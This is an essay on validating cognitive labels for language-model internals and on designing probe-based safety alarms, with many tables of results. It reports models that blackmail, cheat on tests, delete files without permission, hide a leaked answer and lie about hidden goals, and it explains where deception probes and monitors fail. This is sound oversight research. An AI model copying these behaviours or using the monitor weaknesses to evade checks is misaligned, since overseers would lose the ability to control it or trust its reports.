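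Recordings were misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording examined five transistors whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. When they analysed all the transistors together, they found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. Labelling the patterns this way is correct, but it explains very little about how the chip processes information.

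If removing a direction stops a model from blackmailing people, the direction might still represent something much more general that blackmail requires, such as what other people know. In the same way, removing a single transistor stopped Donkey Kong from running, though the transistor wasn't specific to that game. Jonas and Kording suggest using tasks that isolate one operation. Prompts that differ by a single digit, like those with different Tylenol doses, come close to this.

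They also warn against generalising from chips to brains. The same caution applies to language models, which get their structure from training rather than from a circuit designer. But if a method mislabels the parts of a chip, researchers need some other reason to trust it on a model.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe that learns from labelled examples can succeed by memorising them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that read parts of speech off the activations of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible tags such as singular noun. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus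 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the largest one learns random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has used, so the result isn't evidence that ELMo lacks grammar either. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

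A result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) complicates this test. The paper's probe scored about 94% on real tags and 74% on random ones, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the same study suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's control assumes that success on random tags reflects only the probe. But each random tag depends on the word it is assigned to, so activations that identify words clearly also make the control task easier.

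A good control therefore randomises the label and preserves anything else that could predict it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch it in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the success labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

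A researcher could test emotion vectors by shuffling the emotion labels among stories on the same topic and recomputing all 171 vectors. If the new vectors still predicted the model's preferences or changed how often it cheated, those effects would be little evidence for the original labels.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The same could happen to someone who looks through a long list of emotion readings from an AI system. If each of 171 readings has a 5% chance of looking unusual in an ordinary conversation, an average of eight or nine will.

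*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose parameters are random. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activation patterns correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe could predict this with some success. A correction for multiple tests removes this result, but it can't show whether a method that does far better than chance on a trained network would do equally well on a random one. To find that out, the researcher has to run the method on random networks too. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 random ones, the result is significant at the usual 5% level, because this would happen by luck only once in 21 times.

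*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. It uses Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies with randomised parameters. For each of 100 directions from each autoencoder, a language model described the text that activated the direction, then used that description to judge which tokens in other examples would activate the same direction.

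In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Only a version that received new random numbers for every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time, scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Measuring how many different tokens activate each direction separated trained from random models better. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they tended to keep responding to only one or a few. The descriptions of the random networks could still be true, since a direction can respond to "river" in a network that has learned nothing about rivers.

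Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. The scores barely changed:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing what activates a direction | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
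| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Even so, the scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

The method for finding emotion vectors would also return 171 vectors from a random network, and those vectors might separate sad stories from happy ones by their vocabulary. But a random network hasn't learned that 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol is dangerous, and steering can't make it cheat at coding because it can't write code. The dose and steering results are therefore better evidence for the labels than the vectors' ability to sort stories.

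### Searching with a list of human words

*The Anthropic Problem*, an essay written from a psychologist's perspective, objects to using a list of 171 human emotions. It argues that researchers who look for these emotions in a system that learned from human text will find them, whether or not they are the best description of what is there.

This is a fair criticism of the search, which can't find a state that people have no word for. It applies less to the causal results, because choosing the word "desperate" didn't guarantee that steering would more than triple the rate of blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues also don't claim that emotions are special, and they note that similar methods could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness. A simple check would be to add plainer words to the list, such as "urgent" or "nearly finished". If "urgent" predicted cheating as well as "desperate"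 does, the emotional label would add nothing.

Human categories can mislead even for ordinary objects. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. A researcher who searched one of the latter models for "fish" might find a component that picks out fish photos accurately and label it "fish", even though it detects fingers.

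Unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders don't need a list, but they can miss rare directions in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and tested how well four kinds of autoencoder recovered the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, each autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. If the states that matter most for safety are rare, an unsupervised search could easily miss them.

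Even if a search starts without labels, someone has to name the directions it finds, which brings human words back in. It therefore makes sense to run searches both with and without labels. If an unnamed direction predicted cheating better than any emotion vector did, researchers would have a good reason to look for a new word.

### Predicting behaviour in new settings

A label can pass all these checks and still be useless. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By this standard, a cognitive label is useful if it helps researchers predict behaviour in new settings better than a plainer description does.

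For "desperate", a plainer description might be the number of failed attempts so far. A researcher could fit one predictor of cheating to that number and another to the number together with the "desperate" reading, using only coding tasks. She could then try both on something quite different, such as a negotiation. If $p_i$ is the probability that a predictor gave to what happened in case $i$, its average error is

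$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A predictor that always gives 0.8 to the true outcome has an error of 0.22, and one that always gives 0.6 has an error of 0.51.

Readings on a vector labeled "desperation" might predict a model's behavior equally well if the vector were named G0034, so the label needs its own test. Desperate people accept bad bargains, so a model with a high reading should accept worse terms than usual. Someone who knew the vector only as G0034 would have no reason to expect that. If predictions like this one succeed, and the researcher wrote them down beforehand, the label has some predictive value.

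*The Anthropic Problem* proposes a rival label for the cheating, learned avoidance. On this account, training punished failure, so the model tries to escape when failure looks inevitable. That suggests the state should come from post-training and concern the model's own failures. But the "desperate" vector also responds to a user's eviction notice, and Hollowell found similar emotion vectors in a model without assistant training. Learned avoidance therefore describes the representation poorly, though it could still explain why the representation leads to cheating, if post-training created that link. Steering the pretrained version of the same model would help settle this. The essay also compares the pattern to a trauma response, another human label that needs the same checks.

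Developmental cognitive interpretability, a recent research agenda, relies even more on prediction. Its proponents use words like "goal" and "motivation" for quantities that predict behaviour, whether or not they match particular activation patterns, and aim to forecast these quantities from a model's training. They tested the idea on small agents that learned to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red diamond, and then another kind. Each agent then chose between two objects. The 24 combinations of colour and shape make 276 possible pairs, but 24 scores, one for each combination, were enough to predict the choices well with a formula much like the one for Elo ratings. The researchers could also forecast the scores of agents whose training sequences they had held out.

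Calling these scores "values" is reasonable because a short list of them summarises a long list of choices and extends to untested agents. But a maze with coloured shapes is a very simple setting, and the researchers have not yet shown that the method works for language models.

### Dismissing a state as role-play

People can also read too little into a state. Someone might accept that steering with "desperate" increases cheating but say that the model is only playing a character, so the result doesn't matter.

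Sofroniew and colleagues give a reason to take the representation of desperation seriously without claiming that the model feels anything. Developers can't specify how an assistant should behave in every situation. Where they haven't, the model draws on what it learned about people from their writing, including how emotions affect behavior. It may therefore act as a desperate person would, even if nobody trained it to. Anyone trying to predict whether the model will cheat needs to know about this representation, whatever they believe about its feelings.

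"Role-play" is also a label, and it can be tested. If a model were only playing a desperate character, we would expect it to sound desperate without actually doing what a desperate person might do. The steered model in the list-summing example wrote in an even tone but produced code that actually cheated. The blackmail experiment is less clear, because the company and its employees were fictional and a model that suspected this might have been acting. But calling the behaviour role-play doesn't explain why steering the model along one direction changes how often it happens.

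### From a research result to a headline

Careful wording in a paper may not survive for long. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found the J-space. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* covered the announcement and quoted the company's video and its post on X. The description became more human at each step:

| Where it appeared | Wording | What it adds |
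|---|---|---|
| Technical definition | Representations the model is disposed to put into words | |
| Anthropic's post | Claude performs reasoning steps "in its head" | A thinker |
| Anthropic's video | What Claude "is thinking, but not telling us" | Concealment |
| Axios headline | Claude "has carved out its own space to ponder" | A place it made for itself |

The company itself introduced two of these three additions. "Not telling us" suggests that Claude is withholding something, but the definition implies only that the model could have put the content into words. "Carved out" suggests that Claude made the space for its own use, but training produced it. The article also describes a "separate area", but the J-space has no units of its own.

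The article is more careful than its headline and says early on that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. It also notes that the research paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times without claiming that the model is conscious, so it is hard to blame journalists alone for the emphasis.

In one of the company's demonstrations, Claude was asked to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, and "bridge" and "California" appeared in the J-space. Claude may have been thinking about the bridge, or the instruction may simply have activated related words. One could test this by comparing the result with prompts that mention the bridge but don't ask Claude to think about it. In another demonstration, a model secretly trained to sabotage code had "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in its J-space at the start of ordinary coding answers. These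 words could be more useful because the answers themselves looked unremarkable, but their value as a warning depends on how often they also appear in models that weren't trained to sabotage anything.

### What to report with a label

Researchers who give an internal state a cognitive name could make it easier to judge by reporting five things:

1. The definition. State which measurement the word refers to, and which properties of the human state it is meant to include. For "desperate", this would mean saying that the vector comes from stories and that the label doesn't imply a lasting mood.
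2. The controls. Report results for shuffled labels, random directions of the same length and, where possible, a network with random parameters.
3. Rival labels. Name the best plainer description, such as "urgent" or "many failed attempts", and show how well it predicts the same behaviour.
4. Failed predictions. Sofroniew and colleagues set a good example by reporting that their probe for a lasting emotional state did badly on ordinary documents.
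5. The strength of the claim. Say whether the evidence supports a claim about representation, influence, role or feeling, and use the same wording in the abstract, the video and the press release.

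## Setting a safety alarm on a labelled internal state

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use and treating an extreme "desperate" or "angry" reading as a warning that the model may be about to misbehave. This fits their finding that steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common and that the written reasoning didn't always show it. But an alarm needs more than a correlation with harm. Someone has to choose the harm and the state, measure the state's normal range, set a threshold, decide what happens when a reading crosses it, and recheck all of this whenever the model changes.

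### What developers have documented

In April 2026, the month the emotion study appeared, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic's researchers used emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features to investigate transcripts from training and from the company's own coding sessions. In one training episode, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this. The solution was valid, so checking only the result would not have revealed a problem. The researchers were concerned that rewarding such a solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

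According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic also had an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts at the 99th percentile. This threshold selects about one transcript in 100 regardless of how many are harmful, which is useful for deciding what to read first. *Section 5*, a companion summary, describes emotion probes in the card's assessment of the model's welfare, with some readings taken during deployment. People used these methods to find episodes to study or to assess the model, whereas an alarm has to trigger a response to one particular exchange.

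Probes already run in production for other purposes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mentions several such systems, including Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). This kind of alarm checks for dangerous content, so it doesn't depend on any claim about the model's emotions.

### Choosing the harm and the state

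The harm should be defined narrowly enough that people can agree on whether it happened. "Misbehaviour" is too broad, and even "deception" may be. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found no universal detector. On one dataset, matching the probe to a specific type of deception raised its AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697, which is still mediocre. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

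Suppose a developer wants an alarm that detects when a coding agent cheats on its tests. The "desperate" vector is a natural choice to monitor, but harmless things also raise it. It responds when desperation is relevant at that point in the text, whether the desperate person is a character in a story or a user who has received an eviction notice. It probably also responds when a model is honestly struggling with a task, so a model that fails ten times and then reports that the task is impossible may have a high reading without having done anything wrong. The developer can avoid some false alarms by reading the vector only on text the agent writes while coding, but this doesn't prevent the ones caused by honest difficulty.

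An alarm on "desperate" would tend to miss harmful actions that come with calm. Anthropic collected coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there repeatedly. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, too, readings for pleasant emotions were higher before destructive actions than before similar turns in which the model stopped to think.

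It also matters when the alarm checks the reading. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses an episode from the card in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during the genuine attempts and fell once the model settled on a trivial workaround. It rose again briefly when the model doubted this approach, and then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. An alarm that checked only the final answer would have missed the earlier rises in "desperate". To catch them, it would have to keep the highest reading from the whole session or respond to a sharp rise followed by a fall.

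Peiris argues that emotion vectors may only be a rough measure of the model's representation of its situation, such as how many options are left, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. The two are correlated because people describe such situations in emotional language. But the 171 emotion vectors cannot detect anything represented in a direction at right angles to all of them. In one episode, an earlier version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it without saying so, and widened the confidence interval to look less suspicious. Anthropic reported features related to concealment for episodes of this kind, but not emotion readings. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the same transcripts. Flat readings would show that an emotion alarm misses this harm.

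I find this proposal more convincing than the evidence offered for the situational account. For example, steering with "desperate" increased cheating without making the text sound desperate, which Peiris takes as evidence against desperation as the cause. But a state can affect a decision without affecting the tone of the text. Someone building an alarm needs to know whether a probe for "few options left" predicts cheating better than the "desperate" vector does.

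### Measuring the normal range

Whether a reading counts as high depends on which readings it is compared with, and that choice can decide whether the alarm works. As an invented example, suppose "desperate" readings in ordinary, harmless chats follow a bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 1% of those chats will exceed a threshold of 4.3. If readings during honest but difficult coding have an average of 4 and the same spread, 37% of those harmless sessions will exceed it. Reducing that rate to 1% requires a threshold of about 6.3, which may be too high to catch much cheating.

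An alarm's detection rate also depends on whether its threshold is set using tokens or whole replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reimplemented the probe in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code had set the threshold so that 1% of harmless tokens exceeded it. The probe, however, judged whole replies by their average score. When the threshold was reset so that 1% of harmless replies exceeded it, detection fell to 73.2%.

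Cooney and colleagues don't explain the size of the drop, but differences in reply length could cause one. If three of 100 harmless replies are very short and score high throughout, they contribute so few tokens that a threshold based on tokens can lie below the scores of all three. The alarm then goes off on at least 3% of harmless replies. In a separate reproduction, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) set the threshold using 1,000 harmless replies and got a detection rate of 86.7%, which it describes as matching the original. A probe's reported detection rate can evidently depend a lot on how the threshold is set.

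False alarms accumulate when an agent works in many steps. If each harmless step has a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, and the steps are independent, a harmless session of 100 steps has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, because $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. A developer who wants few interrupted sessions therefore has to base the threshold on the false-alarm rate per session.

### Setting the threshold

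Most exchanges are harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a model handles one million exchanges, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the alarm catches 90% of the harmful ones. The alarm then catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and by Bayes' rule the share of alarms that are correct is 90 divided by the total number of alarms.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
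|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Every row assumes a 90% detection rate, which is optimistic because raising the threshold normally lowers detection. The bottom row is also hard to verify. If an alarm never goes off in $n$ harmless test exchanges, one can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about $3/n$. Establishing a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm. A set of 1,000 is enough to estimate a rate of 1%, since about ten exchanges should exceed the threshold, but it is too small to estimate a rate of 0.01%.

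AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose 2% of harmless exchanges score above nearly every harmful one, and the other 98% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is about 0.98, but if the threshold is set so that only 1% of harmless exchanges trigger the alarm, the alarm misses nearly every harmful exchange.

*AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe on its activations to detect falsification, one of three kinds of deception in the benchmark. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns exceeded it, but only 18.9% when the threshold was raised so that 1% did. The test also shows that a probe can detect deception by someone other than the model it monitors, since GLM-4.7-Flash was only reading what another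 agent had done.

### Deception probes in new settings

Deception probes have been tested more thoroughly than emotion alarms, so they give the best indication of how an alarm might perform outside the data used to build it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. Cooney and colleagues tested this probe and three other detectors on models that had learned to lie in training. One of these models believes that the user is female. It uses the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but answers no when the user asks whether it knows their gender. The researchers knew that this answer was a lie because the model's written reasoning mentions both the belief and the decision to deny it.

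The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe could still partly distinguish lies from honest responses, with an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars. Its failure was therefore partly due to the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat.

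Role-play causes a different kind of failure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight earlier probes flagged false statements made by models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most did fairly well when the true statements came from an ordinary assistant, but a probe could succeed there by detecting the character's instructions. So the researchers then placed true and false answers after the same instructions. In another test, the model had to put its answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer "(13)" broke this rule, while the wrong answer "[11]" followed it.

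| Probe (AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B) | Different instructions | Same instructions | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructed pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Cooney, "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cundy and Gleave, paired replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the bracket test, so they tended to rate correct answers as lies when those answers broke a formatting rule. The probe in the third row had the largest training set of the eight, with 129,776 replies, which suggests that more data alone doesn't remove this confusion. von Klinski and colleagues fixed the problem by adding training examples in which the instructions require a false answer. Because they designed this data to pass the bracket test, their good result on it is less informative than the improvement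 on role-play.

These results also show why developers have to decide which harm an alarm should detect before they set it. When a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, the model makes false statements without deceiving the user, which should set off an alarm for misinformation but not one for deception. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) responded to whether the model was under deceptive instructions, even when its answer was correct. They might be useful for detecting such instructions, but they can't show that anyone received a false answer. Probes trained only on neutral wording also failed after trivial changes of style, although adding four styles to the training data let them handle unfamiliar ones.

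### The best results so far

Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses with a larger and more varied dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Most of their labels depend on whether the model contradicts something stated earlier in the text, so nobody has to guess what the model believes. They tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each action they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

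On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such sabotage tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Probes had a clearer advantage at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large language model. Probes also need much less compute, because the agent already computes most of the activations.

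Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same transcripts they used to measure detection, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse. The agents were following instructions to sabotage the task, and an agent that decides to do so by itself might have different activations. The longer sessions of a second test, BashArena, produced false positives until the question was specifically about a hidden side task, which a developer may not know to ask about. The researchers also say that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

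They also tested the probe on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work, and it reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five. On this task, asking a model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", worked about as well as probing its internal state. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for asking and 0.908 for the probe.

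The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When its instructions identified the user as a paying business customer, the probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false positive rate. When they identified the user as being on the free tier, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance. One explanation is that the model takes on a different character for free users, and that this character doesn't represent itself as having the goal. A developer who tested the alarm only on free accounts would conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

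### Reading the J-space in audits

A deception probe needs examples of deception, while the J-space can surface a concept that nobody thought to look for. The tool behind it, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final vector at the same token or a later one, $t'$. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts and converts the result into a list of words:

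$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token. Because of the averaging, the words at the top of the list are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not it says them this time.

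In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and the misbehaving model's J-space contained the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its J-space contained "secretly" and "trick". Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" also appeared during safety evaluations when the model's answers didn't mention them.

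Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, welcome this as a way to find covert thoughts. They also describe a case in which the model received fabricated search results and its J-space contained "fake", "fraud", "poison" and "injection". The model had apparently recognised someone else's trick, which is what a developer would want, but an alarm on the word "fraud" would go off just as it would if the model were planning a fraud.

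An alarm based on the lens would also have many chances to be wrong. If "secretly" appeared near the top of the list at one in 5,000 token positions in harmless code (an invented figure), it would have an 18% chance of appearing there at least once during a 1,000-token answer. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it. Neither problem is serious in an audit, where someone reads the context of every finding, but an alarm would need a measured false positive rate for each word.

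J-space readings may be more useful for checking the tests themselves. In some evaluations, the readings included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the situation as artificial. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. Anyone who sets a threshold using test scenarios should check the readings for such words, because the model may behave differently when it takes a situation to be real.

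### Alarms that don't use a cognitive label

A developer who wants to catch cheating can set the alarm on the act itself instead of measuring desperation. In the list-summing task from the emotion study, the model's shortcut worked only for evenly spaced numbers. Running its function on a few lists of unevenly spaced numbers would expose the shortcut, whatever the model's state when it wrote the code. When cheating is harder to check for automatically, a language model can look for it by reading the agent's actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also mention probes that other researchers have trained to detect reward hacking.

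Another alternative is to record activations from normal use, without any labels, and flag those that are unusual. A standard measure is

$$D^2 = (a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)$$

where $a$ is the current activation, $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ describes how the entries normally vary together. Suppose two readings each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 1.5, $D^2$ is about 2.4. If one is at 1.5 and the other at −1.5, it is 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself. An alarm on either reading alone would miss the second case.

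| Alarm | What it needs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled state, such as "desperate" | Text that conveys the state | May give a warning before the act | Goes off in harmless cases and misses calm harm |
| Harmful act | A definition of the act and examples of it | People can check whether it was right | Misses acts that nobody defined |
| Unlabelled activations | A record of normal use | May catch unforeseen problems | Unusual activity is often harmless and hard to explain |

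To detect cheating on tests, I would start with an alarm on the act itself, because its errors are the easiest to measure. An alarm on the "desperate" reading would then have to improve on that one, for instance by catching more cases with the same number of false alarms, or by warning early enough to prevent irreversible damage. Unlabelled detection makes most sense for finding transcripts for people to read, since a rare language or an unusual file format could trigger it as easily as sabotage.

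### Deciding the response

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much effort each one takes to check. In the illustrative example, a 1% false positive rate means about 111 false alarms for every harm caught. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to check them all. If the alarm only triggers an automatic check, the same rate may be reasonable.

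A second monitor could therefore read only the flagged exchanges. Suppose it recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would pass on 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% would be correct. At five minutes each, a person could check them all in about 15 hours. This assumes that the two monitors' errors are unrelated. If both wrongly flag fiction, the second will filter out far fewer false alarms. A text monitor is a sensible addition to a probe because it uses different evidence.

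Stronger evidence can also trigger a stronger response. After a single high reading, the system might add a log entry. If the second monitor confirms the reading, the system might pause the agent before it deletes files or sends anything outside the company. Shutting down the session should require evidence of a harmful act, since a desperate user or a difficult task could explain the reading.

Automatically steering the model towards "calm" when the alarm goes off could make matters worse. In experiments on destructive actions in Mythos Preview, steering towards "relaxed" and "peaceful" reduced deliberation. Steering with a feature for the harmful act is also unpredictable. Strongly amplifying "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to continue searching for passwords and other credentials. In some other settings, moderate amplification of similar features made the harmful action more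 likely, and only higher strengths led to refusal. Pausing the agent and asking a person is slower but has fewer surprising effects.

### Rechecking after an update

Updating a model can change what a reading means. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during post-training. So a vector from the old version may give plausible readings in the new one but no longer predict the same behaviour. Developers should recompute the vector, measure a new normal range and repeat the steering tests after even a small update.

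Models may also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that statements about being evaluated are significantly more common in the model's output than in that of earlier models. A threshold based on staged scenarios might then reflect the model's behaviour when it recognises a test, so the harmless cases should include some from real use.

Some updates target the monitored state itself. In its summary of the emotion study, Anthropic suggests teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation, which might reduce cheating. This training might also lower the "desperate" reading when the model still cheats, so the alarm would miss those cases. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect.

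A developer can't detect such a failure by reading a random sample of the exchanges that the alarm didn't flag. In the illustrative example, only 10 of about 990,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 on average to find one. A more practical test is to keep a collection of known harmful transcripts out of training, run each new version on them, and check whether the alarm still flags as large a share of them as before. The collection should include calm cheating and concealment as well as the desperate kind, because otherwise the test would miss the same cases that the alarm misses.

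## Using cognitive categories to build benchmarks

Benchmarks compare whole models, unlike alarms, which assess one exchange at a time. Researchers have used cognitive categories to build two kinds of benchmark. A behavioural benchmark groups test questions by ability, such as memory or reasoning, and scores the model's answers. An internal map groups activations by the function they seem to serve, then measures how active each group is or what happens when someone changes it. A result labelled "memory" may therefore describe either how well a model answers memory questions or what it computes while answering, depending on the kind of benchmark.

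### From a taxonomy of abilities to a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its categories of ability from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and each of those into narrower ones. The paper adapts ten of the broad abilities and makes each worth 10% of the total score.

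| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

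The project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so neither score describes a current model.

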